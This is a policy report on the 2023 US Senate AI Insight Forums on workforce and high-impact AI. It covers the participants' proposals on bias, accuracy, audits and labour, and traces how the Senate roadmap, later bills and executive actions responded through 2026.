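Yvette Badu-Nimako said the communities the National Urban League serves are rightly sceptical of new technology but optimistic about its uses. Badu-Nimako (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, suggested that hospitals could combine AI with health records to identify pregnant patients at high risk of complications, then monitor them more closely or refer them to better-equipped hospitals. According to federal data she cited, 60 percent of maternal deaths in the United States are preventable. She said agencies could also use AI to work out who qualifies for food assistance, Medicaid and other benefits, which would spare applicants some paperwork. She warned that the same technology could amplify racism in medicine if nobody checked it.

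She also cared about who would build the systems and profit from them. In 2002 Black people made up nearly 11 percent of the workforce but only 8 percent of workers in computer and mathematical jobs, and both shares were about the same in 2016.

She mainly asked for the White House's AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for automated systems, to become binding policy across the administration. She also wanted prompt federal guidance on the algorithms landlords use to screen tenants, and a Federal Trade Commission rule to minimise the data companies collect. Several of her requests were for an upcoming executive order, but Biden had already signed it two days before the date on her statement.

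The Service Employees International Union argued in its letter that employers already used electronic monitoring and automated management to suppress union activity and push people to the point of injury. Unlike the hotel union's statement that morning, the letter gave no cases or figures for these harms. The union proposed that companies should have to prove their systems were not harmful before releasing them, as drug makers do, which was among the day's most demanding proposals. It also wanted Congress to pass the PRO Act, which would strengthen the right to organise, and two antitrust bills aimed at large technology companies. It argued that liability should fall on the companies that profit most from AI.

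### Biased systems and systems that do not work

Arvind Narayanan thought that limited accuracy was a more basic fault than bias in much high-impact AI. He was writing about predictive AI, which learns from past cases how likely a patient is to return to hospital, a borrower to repay or a defendant to reoffend. He argued that the accuracy of these systems is inherently limited because the outcomes depend on many things that nobody can know at the time of the decision. This limit doesn't apply to translation software, because a correct answer already exists.

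His leading example was Epic's tool for predicting sepsis. Epic, which also had a representative at the forum, claimed an accuracy of 76 to 83 percent, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool before an independent evaluation put the figure at 63 percent. This is probably the evaluation that Castillo had cited in the morning. The percentage measures how well the tool ranks patients by risk. Given one patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't, a tool that scores 63 percent assigns the higher risk to the patient who develops it 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

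Hain wrote about a model at Stanford that flags patients whose condition may worsen, and didn't mention the sepsis tool. He said the model had helped reduce cases of deterioration by 20 percent, but didn't explain what the reduction was measured against. If the figure is sound, some predictive tools are useful, which strengthens the case for testing each product independently. Narayanan's evidence on criminal justice was more damaging to the industry. Tools that predict reoffending scored around 70 percent, and a formula using only a person's age and number of prior arrests did as well.

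A system can be biased even if it works exactly as designed. Optum, a health company, sold a tool that predicted patients' future costs, and hospitals used it to decide whom to help first. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the tool gave them lower priority than white patients with the same conditions. Optum answered that the tool had predicted costs accurately, but even if it had, cost was a poor measure of need.

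A system can also fail to work for anyone. A hiring tool that scored applicants at random would reject every group at about the same rate, so it could pass a bias audit and still be worthless. Stoyanovich cited an audit of personality-prediction tools in which a candidate's score could depend on whether the résumé was a PDF or plain text. Narayanan told Miller that for some products, such as those that analyse videos of job candidates, the question was "do they work for anyone?" He knew of no peer-reviewed validation of any automated hiring tool, and the bias audits of two leading ones had not examined whether the tools worked.

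New York City's Local Law 144 has the same gap. It requires employers to tell job seekers that an automated tool will screen them and requires a limited audit for bias, but it does not require anyone to show that the tool picks good employees or to explain to applicants why it screened them out. Stoyanovich called the law a good first step that failed to weed out bad vendors.

Narayanan proposed that companies disclose how well their systems perform and that outside auditors check those systems after release. He also proposed that policymakers consider minimum performance requirements for the most consequential decisions. He left the details to each sector. Setting a minimum would be difficult, because the right standard depends on how well people decide without the tool. A weak sepsis warning tool may still be useful if staff would otherwise notice fewer cases, but it may do harm if false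 alarms distract them. He wanted public lists of automated systems, explanations that people could use to contest decisions, and stricter rules for government purchasing. He thought existing agencies could do all this better than a new regulator, because they know their industries.

Stoyanovich wanted Congress to require public disclosure of AI use, including what each system is for and how its makers tested it. She wanted an independent body to enforce the rule because New York City's government had promised for years to disclose its own systems and had named disappointingly few. She also wanted the disclosures to be understandable. The city had released the lottery numbers that determine children's priority for middle schools in hexadecimal, a base-16 notation. Her son's number began with "a5", which is 165 on a scale of 256 and put him at about the 65th percentile, but few parents could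 have worked that out.

She proposed a tax on high-impact AI, similar to a carbon tax, to pay for research, education and regulation. Four leading AI companies had announced a safety research fund of just over $10 million, which she called negligible compared with their combined value. She also asked for a federal inquiry into AI's environmental costs, which nobody yet had enough information to measure.

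### Audits, data and outside scrutiny

O'Neil begins an audit by asking whom a system could fail. In *Dealing with High Impact AI* (2023), she described a three-step method. The auditor first specifies how the system will be used, because the same software may be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. The auditor next asks each affected group how the system could hurt or help them, then measures those concerns and ranks them by urgency. O'Neil compared the result to an aircraft cockpit, with a dial for each serious risk and a red line that marks when the operator should act.

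O'Neil wanted fairness explained in plain statements about how a system treats people. Her hypothetical example was a student-loan system in which average interest rates differ by less than one percentage point between racial groups, after accounting for borrowers' credit scores. Rice and Harrison both thought credit scores reflect past discrimination, and if they do, adjusting for them hides some of the harm. In the illustration above, adjusting for neighbourhood removes the whole gap between groups A and B. O'Neil's method lets regulators help choose the measures and thresholds, and that choice could determine whether a lender passes.

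O'Neil was also less confident than others about explaining individual decisions. She thought it hard enough to explain the predictions of a simple statistical model, let alone a sophisticated one. Girouard wrote that Upstart gave every declined applicant reasons, using SHAP values to identify the factors that contributed most to the model's conclusion. Narayanan took a middle position, arguing that regulators can learn how a system was built and how it behaves without seeing every internal step.

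O'Neil sells audits, so she had an interest in demand for them, but she wrote that no universal checklist could establish the safety of all AI systems. In May 2026, she and Frazier also discussed on the podcast *Scaling Laws* how audits can create a false sense of security (Frazier and O'Neil, 2026).

Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, wanted scrutiny to start earlier, with the data. She told Miller that developers should measure data scientifically, instead of using whatever is available and fixing problems afterwards. When she testified to a Senate subcommittee the following year, measuring data, models and systems was one of her four main themes (Mitchell, 2024, *Oversight of AI*).

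Surya Mattu, a data journalist who runs a lab at Princeton, gave the best evidence that a rule can fail without outside scrutiny. Federal law restricts the sharing of patients' health information, yet he and his colleagues found that a third of top hospitals' websites were sending patient data to Facebook through a tracking tool. They used ordinary browser software that web developers use for testing. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, Mattu (2023) proposed an "inspectability API" for AI, a standard connection through which people could export their data from a service and share it with researchers or journalists. He acknowledged that applying this to AI needed more research, but thought companies could at least tell people when AI was helping to make decisions about them and which of their data had been used in training.

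### What industry wanted from regulation

Hain also wanted some transparency, but he thought details of training data were useful for predictive models and not for systems such as ChatGPT, which need extremely broad data. He was considering what clinicians need to judge a medical tool. Mattu wanted ChatGPT's makers to disclose their sources so that writers and artists would know when a company was profiting from their work. Each could be right for his own purpose, but a single disclosure rule would have to serve both purposes.

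Hain complained mainly about overlapping rules. Two parts of the federal health department, the Food and Drug Administration and the office for health information technology, were addressing software that supports clinical decisions. He asked for rules specific to health care, with lighter treatment for low-risk uses. He warned that patients might end up with better AI than their doctors if regulators restricted clinicians' tools but not public chatbots.

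Girouard also wanted simple rules and clear jurisdiction, but he did not treat regulation as an obstacle. He credited lending laws dating back to the 1970s with giving Upstart principles to follow, and described years of weekly and even daily work with the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. He had no doubt that other uses of AI would need new regulation. Natarajan asked for no specific rule and emphasised training and research partnerships, including Capital One's commitment of $1 million a year for five years to a federal AI research programme.

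Jason Oxman, who represented technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the Senate was "deeply interested" in AI's potential to do good and in addressing any gaps. His remark was more about the senators' attitude than about what his members wanted. Neither the Examiner nor Miller reported what Tulsee Doshi of Google or Reggie Townsend of SAS contributed.

### Clearview and the shortage of time

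Critics objected to Hoan Ton-That's presence because Clearview had trained its system on images of people's faces collected without their consent. Evan Greer, who made the arson comparison, also called the company's business model "fundamentally incompatible with basic human rights". According to Miller, Ton-That defended facial recognition by saying that Ukraine had used Clearview to identify Russian soldiers and that investigators had used it to track down child predators. The labour representative's reply about workers and protesters concerned who else might use the technology, and against whom, and did not dispute those uses. Successful cases can't settle that question or whether Clearview should have taken the images.

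The disagreement went beyond accuracy. Schumer had introduced facial recognition as a problem of bias, and O'Neil cited research showing that it worked less well for women and people with darker skin. More accurate software would reduce those errors but also make protesters easier to identify. Badu-Nimako's statement linked the over-surveillance of Black communities to improper arrests, deaths and the tracking of racial justice protesters. Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*, a report on the Senate's later roadmap, complained that the forum had included no critics of law enforcement technology. That claim is too strong, given what Badu-Nimako wrote and what the labour representative said, though none of the invited groups specialised in policing.

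Facial recognition took up time that other participants wanted for other subjects. Miller reported that the banks' representatives had talked mainly about benefits. Harrison wanted to ask what made lenders keep looking for fairer models. Girouard's bias tests are a partial answer, but Upstart shared the results with lenders and regulators, not with the public. Mattu wanted more discussion of consent, which he thought was hard to separate from the lack of a comprehensive federal privacy law. When asked what else she would have liked to discuss, Mitchell answered "EVERYTHING" and then singled out data and consent.

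### Schumer's closing remarks

Schumer ended by saying the discussion had made clear that unchecked bias in AI can cause real harm, especially to marginalised communities, that AI can also empower communities if people build and use it well, and that the federal government must help create guardrails against bias.

The statements support the warning about harm. Rice, Harrison, Badu-Nimako, O'Neil and Narayanan gave examples, and Girouard, who thought lenders could avoid bias, agreed that they had to test for it. The evidence for empowerment is weaker. Girouard's lending figures are the most concrete, but they come from the company selling the product. Badu-Nimako's maternal health proposal and Stoyanovich's radiology example were hopes for what AI might do.

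Participants broadly supported a federal role, but their proposals differed greatly. Rice wanted a comprehensive law, and the Service Employees wanted companies to prove safety in advance. Narayanan wanted to work through existing agencies, and Natarajan was largely content with banks' own controls. Schumer's call for guardrails covered only bias. It left out a complaint that Narayanan and Stoyanovich had both made in writing, that some products don't work for anyone. A rule against bias alone would let an employer keep using a hiring tool that was equally useless for every applicant.

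## What became of the proposals and predictions, 2024 to 2026

The four hosts published their policy roadmap on 15 May 2024, six and a half months after the two forums. Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024) reported that the 31-page document made recommendations on funding priorities and new legislation. Senate committees would still have to write any laws, and the hosts mostly asked them to "consider", "explore" or "develop" legislation.

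### The roadmap and the written statements

The table sets requests from the participants' written statements beside what the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote in the roadmap.

| Request | Made by | Roadmap, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and retraining | Knox, Atkinson, unions and others | Yes: encourages bills with incentives for employers and workers |
| A say for workers in how employers use AI | Unions | Partly: encourages consultation, creates no right to it |
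| Stronger bargaining rights | Salaam, Castillo, Keyser, Service Employees | No |
| Limits on surveillance or automated management at work | All five morning unions, Gaspard, Acemoglu | No |
| A commission on the safety net and a 12-month plan for changing it | Korinek | No: asks for "exploration" of displacement by general-purpose AI |
| Better unemployment insurance | Gaspard, Atkinson | No |
| More even taxes on labour and capital | Acemoglu | No |
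| Public research on AI that complements workers | Acemoglu | Not specifically: seeks at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation |
| A comprehensive law against AI discrimination | Rice | No: relies on existing law and asks committees to look for gaps |
| Minimum performance requirements | Narayanan | Partly: case-by-case testing of high-risk uses "if necessary" |
| Proof of safety before release | Service Employees; Castillo for health care | Partly: asks committees when testing before release should be compulsory |
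| Public disclosure of AI use | Stoyanovich | Partly: asks committees to consider rules that do "not inhibit innovation" |
| Less collection of personal data | Badu-Nimako | Yes: supports a comprehensive federal privacy law |
| Stricter government purchasing | Narayanan | Yes: wants testing, but also faster purchasing of systems that pass |
| An inquiry into AI's environmental costs | Stoyanovich | Partly: wants data centres' energy use in voluntary federal surveys |
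| Clearer rules for medical AI | Hain | Yes: wants a "predictable regulatory structure" |

The workforce chapter also called for easier immigration for highly skilled workers in science and technology. Schumer had named this as a lesson of the workforce forum, although it barely featured in the statements. The idea may have come from the second forum, on innovation, held the week before, since the roadmap lists skilled immigration among the suggestions made there.

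In their summary of the workforce forum, the senators mentioned uncertainty about the pace of change, the need for training and the value of consulting workers. They left out surveillance and bargaining, although Schumer had mentioned protecting workers' rights in his first lesson that day. Consultation is much weaker than what the unions wanted, because an employer can consult its staff about monitoring software and still install it over their objections.

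The hosts addressed Korinek's central worry in two places in the roadmap. In the workforce chapter, they encouraged work on a policy framework for general-purpose AI that might displace people. In the national security chapter, they asked committees to define AGI, assess how likely it was and how serious the risks would be, and base policy on the results. Korinek had asked for much the same analysis of wages and benefits, but he had also said who should do it and by when. The roadmap set no deadline for either task.

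On high-impact AI, the hosts started from the position that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws must apply to AI systems. They wanted regulators to have the information they need to enforce them, and wrote that a system too opaque to understand "may be unacceptable" where the law requires an explanation. This was close to Narayanan's preference for working through existing agencies, but it left out most of the requirements he wanted those agencies to impose.

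For lending, they supported a review of gaps in financial regulation and a law requiring lenders to use "accurate and representative data". That would not fully address Rice's concern, because accurate data about a segregated housing market still reflects the effects of segregation. For housing, they asked committees only to investigate the opportunities and risks. The chapter did not mention facial recognition, which had taken up much of the afternoon, though it asked committees to review whether some unnamed uses of AI should be banned or tightly limited.

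The chapter's wording on disparate impact was especially cautious, and more tentative than the evidence the senators reported having heard. They acknowledged that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact" and encouraged committees to explore how AI might affect parts of the population differently, "both positively and negatively". In November, Schumer had told the afternoon participants that biased systems were already causing "real pain", and the roadmap's summary of that forum recorded participants saying that the effects were "not hypothetical".

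### The critics and the hosts' answer

*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that civil society groups reacted to the roadmap almost entirely with disappointment or condemnation, while IBM's chief executive praised it. The critics' main complaint was that the senators had put industry's interests ahead of the public's and proposed few enforceable measures. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union singled out the sentence on disparate impact and pointed to tenant-screening tools that attach other people's criminal or eviction records to applicants with similar names, an error that falls hardest on Black and Latino people. He wanted mandatory audits, notice to the people affected, and an end to the use of systems whose harms nobody could fix.

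Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the roadmap, two of them in the appendix. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, who took part in the fifth forum, called the roadmap more of a treadmill. Maya Wiley, a participant in the first forum, welcomed it as "a first small step" but thought the focus on innovation overshadowed the harms.

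Five days after the roadmap came out, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and 52 other organisations and advocates published a "shadow report" (EPIC, 2024). In it, Friends of the Earth and its co-signatories complained about the lack of critics of police technology. Axios (2024) quoted the report's warning that a process beginning "with industry in the driver's seat" would fail the public interest. This complaint about industry influence fits the guest list of the first forum, where most participants came from companies or trade associations, better than those of 1 November, where business had fewer than half the seats. It is stronger as a criticism of the roadmap's text, which omits the unions' main demands.

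In the roadmap's introduction, the hosts described it as a list of areas of consensus, "not an exhaustive menu", meant to complement the work of committees. The four hosts, two Democrats and two Republicans, could agree on training more easily than on bargaining rights. This explains the omissions, and it means that a proposal's absence is little evidence of how good the case for it was.

Kak and Myers West, who ran the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, called the forums a "stalling tactic" that had diverted the momentum for regulation. There is no public evidence that the hosts intended to delay regulation. Whether the forums did delay it depends partly on what Congress did next.

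### The bills that the hosts endorsed

The roadmap's workforce and high-impact chapters each backed a bill on measuring or reviewing the effects of AI. Senators had introduced both bills before 1 November 2023, so neither came from that day's discussions.

The first, S. 2138, would have had the Bureau of Labor Statistics record the jobs automation destroyed and created and the skills in demand. It would also have set up an advisory board on workforce development. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Todd Young, one of the forum hosts, sponsored it, according to LegiScan's *US SB2138* (2023). The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on 22 June 2023. In January 2025, as that Congress ended, LegiScan listed no later action.

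The four hosts introduced the second bill, S. 3050, on 17 October 2023, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI Advancement Act of 2023*, 2023). Most of it concerned the military, including rewards for people who find flaws in the Defense Department's AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023* (2023). The roadmap endorsed only Section 3, which would have given the Federal Reserve and four other financial regulators 90 days to report on their "gap in knowledge" about AI (U.S. Senate, 2023). Such a report might have helped Rice and Harrison make their case, but it would not have required lenders to test anything. BillTrack50 lists the bill as dead on 3 January 2025.

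Congress kept working on training. In September 2024 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on preparing workers for AI, with witnesses from a human resources association, LinkedIn and two organisations that promote AI education, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *Reading the Room* (2025). No union testified in person, but senators entered into the record a letter from National Nurses United (Castillo's union) and a statement from the AFL-CIO's technology institute.

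Ken Meyer, a witness for the Society for Human Resource Management, discussed New York City's rules on automated hiring tools, which Stoyanovich had thought too weak to weed out bad products. Meyer warned that compliance costs and regulatory uncertainty could lead smaller employers to avoid AI altogether, and he asked for a single federal standard. Both could be right, because a law can be expensive to follow and still fail to check whether a tool picks good employees.

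### The change of president and existing law

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Forum participants who had hoped to build on the order, such as Badu-Nimako, lost their main basis for action in the executive branch. The revocation also supported Schumer's argument that only legislation would last.

The Trump administration also soon began to limit enforcement of some of the existing laws on which the roadmap relied. In Executive Order 14281, of 23 April 2025, Trump made it federal policy to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. He told agencies to give such cases low priority and to review pending ones under the lending and housing discrimination laws. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, with which Girouard's company had worked closely, moved to drop disparate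 impact from its fair-lending rules.

This matters for AI because a ban on intentional discrimination would probably not apply to the lender in the earlier illustration, which did not know which groups applicants belonged to. A disparate-impact claim could apply if a fairer model would predict repayment equally well. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. Private groups such as Rice's could therefore still sue over housing, but with much less help from the federal government.

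Ton-That stepped down as Clearview's chief executive in December 2024 and resigned as president two months later, but he kept a seat on the board.

### New bills on AI and jobs

Members of Congress became more interested in the workforce as AI improved. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counted six bills on the subject between March 2025 and March 2026. The bills dealt mainly with collecting data and supporting training, as the roadmap had.

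Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, and two colleagues introduced the Workforce of the Future Act on 3 December 2025 (U.S. Senate, *Workforce of the Future Act of 2025*, 2025). It would authorise $160 million in grants for technology education and $90 million for training the workers most affected by AI (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, *Workforce of the Future Act One Pager*, 2025). If training cost $5,000 a person, the $90 million would cover 18,000 people. Microsoft, whose representative had asked in 2023 for more training, endorsed the House version (Office of Representative McIver, 2025).

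In March 2026 Mike Rounds, one of the forum hosts, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a commission, as Korinek had. Its members would be experts and members of Congress, and it would recommend legislation on retraining, unemployment insurance and taxes, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers* (2026). Atkinson's think tank, Microsoft and Google endorsed it. People who doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment can support a commission more easily than a new benefit, because they don't have to accept a particular forecast to do so.

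Korinek proposed an operational plan within 12 months, ready to use if wages collapsed. The bill's commission would instead deliver recommendations 13 months after the bill became law, and Congress would then have to act on them. Even if the bill had passed on the day it was introduced, the final report would not have been due until April 2027. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026*, 2026).

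Young revived the main aim of S. 2138 in June 2026. His new bill, with Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would update federal labour surveys, ask businesses about AI every quarter for ten years and require an annual report on AI's effects, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Kelly, Banks Introduce Bill to Track, Inform AI’s Impact* (2026). Congress had meanwhile taken a smaller step. A statement accompanying its 2026 spending law encouraged, but did not require, the Bureau of Labor Statistics to evaluate AI's effects on jobs, according to a letter posted by Capitol Releases in which senators asked for more.

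By the autumn of 2026, some Democrats had moved closer to what Gaspard and the unions had asked for:

- A House bill would tax AI tokens, the small units of text or other data that models process. The money would fund jobs in construction, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment, as reported by Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. It combines something like Gaspard's job guarantee with the tax on job-destroying AI that Lyons had raised.
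- Kelly proposed a trust fund for workers and communities, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI, according to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026).
- Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 October to set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers. Schumer, by then minority leader, co-sponsored it, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*.

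Under Wyden's bill, benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, compared with a usual maximum of 26. Korinek had also wanted support that expanded automatically. But a trigger based on unemployment would not respond if people kept working for much lower wages, which was one of the outcomes he feared.

The unions' requests on surveillance and bargaining made less progress. The Communications Workers were still asking Congress for worker protections in 2026, in a joint letter posted by the Economic Policy Institute. Acemoglu's argument at least came before the Senate again. He wrote "Building Pro-Worker AI" with the economists David Autor and Simon Johnson, and Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution cited the paper in testimony to a Senate subcommittee, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *Testimony from Mark Muro* (2026). The citation does not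 show that senators had adopted the idea.

### The forecasts after three years

The participants' predictions cover different periods. Korinek's fastest scenario, in which machines can do all cognitive work within five years, runs to November 2028, and his 20-year baseline runs to 2043. McKinsey's projection about hours worked, which Gaspard cited, is for 2030. Strain and Atkinson expected disruption to be manageable but gave no date by which to judge that prediction.

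So far, employment has gone more as Strain and Atkinson expected. Blake reported that AI had not caused widespread unemployment by late October 2026. In July, experts thought AI might change the tasks people do at work more than the number of people working, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Even so, many Americans worried that AI could one day put them out of work, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

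AI has advanced much faster than the labour market has changed. By late 2026 the best systems could work for long stretches on programming and mathematics with little human help, which those of November 2023 could not do. This progress weakens Atkinson's reply on AGI, which rested partly on the limits of 2023 systems. It doesn't show that Korinek's fastest scenario will come true, because a system can be very good at some cognitive work without being able to do all of it.

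Low unemployment does not refute his prediction either. He predicted that wages would collapse once machines could do everything a worker does at lower cost, and they cannot yet do that. Low unemployment is evidence against the prediction that mass unemployment would arrive while AI could still do only part of most jobs.

In the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argued that AI's economic effects lag behind its abilities because companies must first turn a new ability into products and organisations must change how they work, which can take decades. They wrote that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and one of their examples was the sepsis tool Narayanan had criticised in 2023. The argument is more persuasive for hospitals than for software, where a company can try a new tool in an afternoon and undo most mistakes.

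Unemployment is also a poor test of Acemoglu's prediction, which was about inequality. Automation could push down wages in some occupations, or lead firms to stop hiring beginners, without raising the overall unemployment rate much. GovAI questioned whether anyone could reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers most likely to lose their jobs. S. 2138 would have required the government to start measuring these effects in 2023. In 2026, Roll Call reported that senators still wanted the data.
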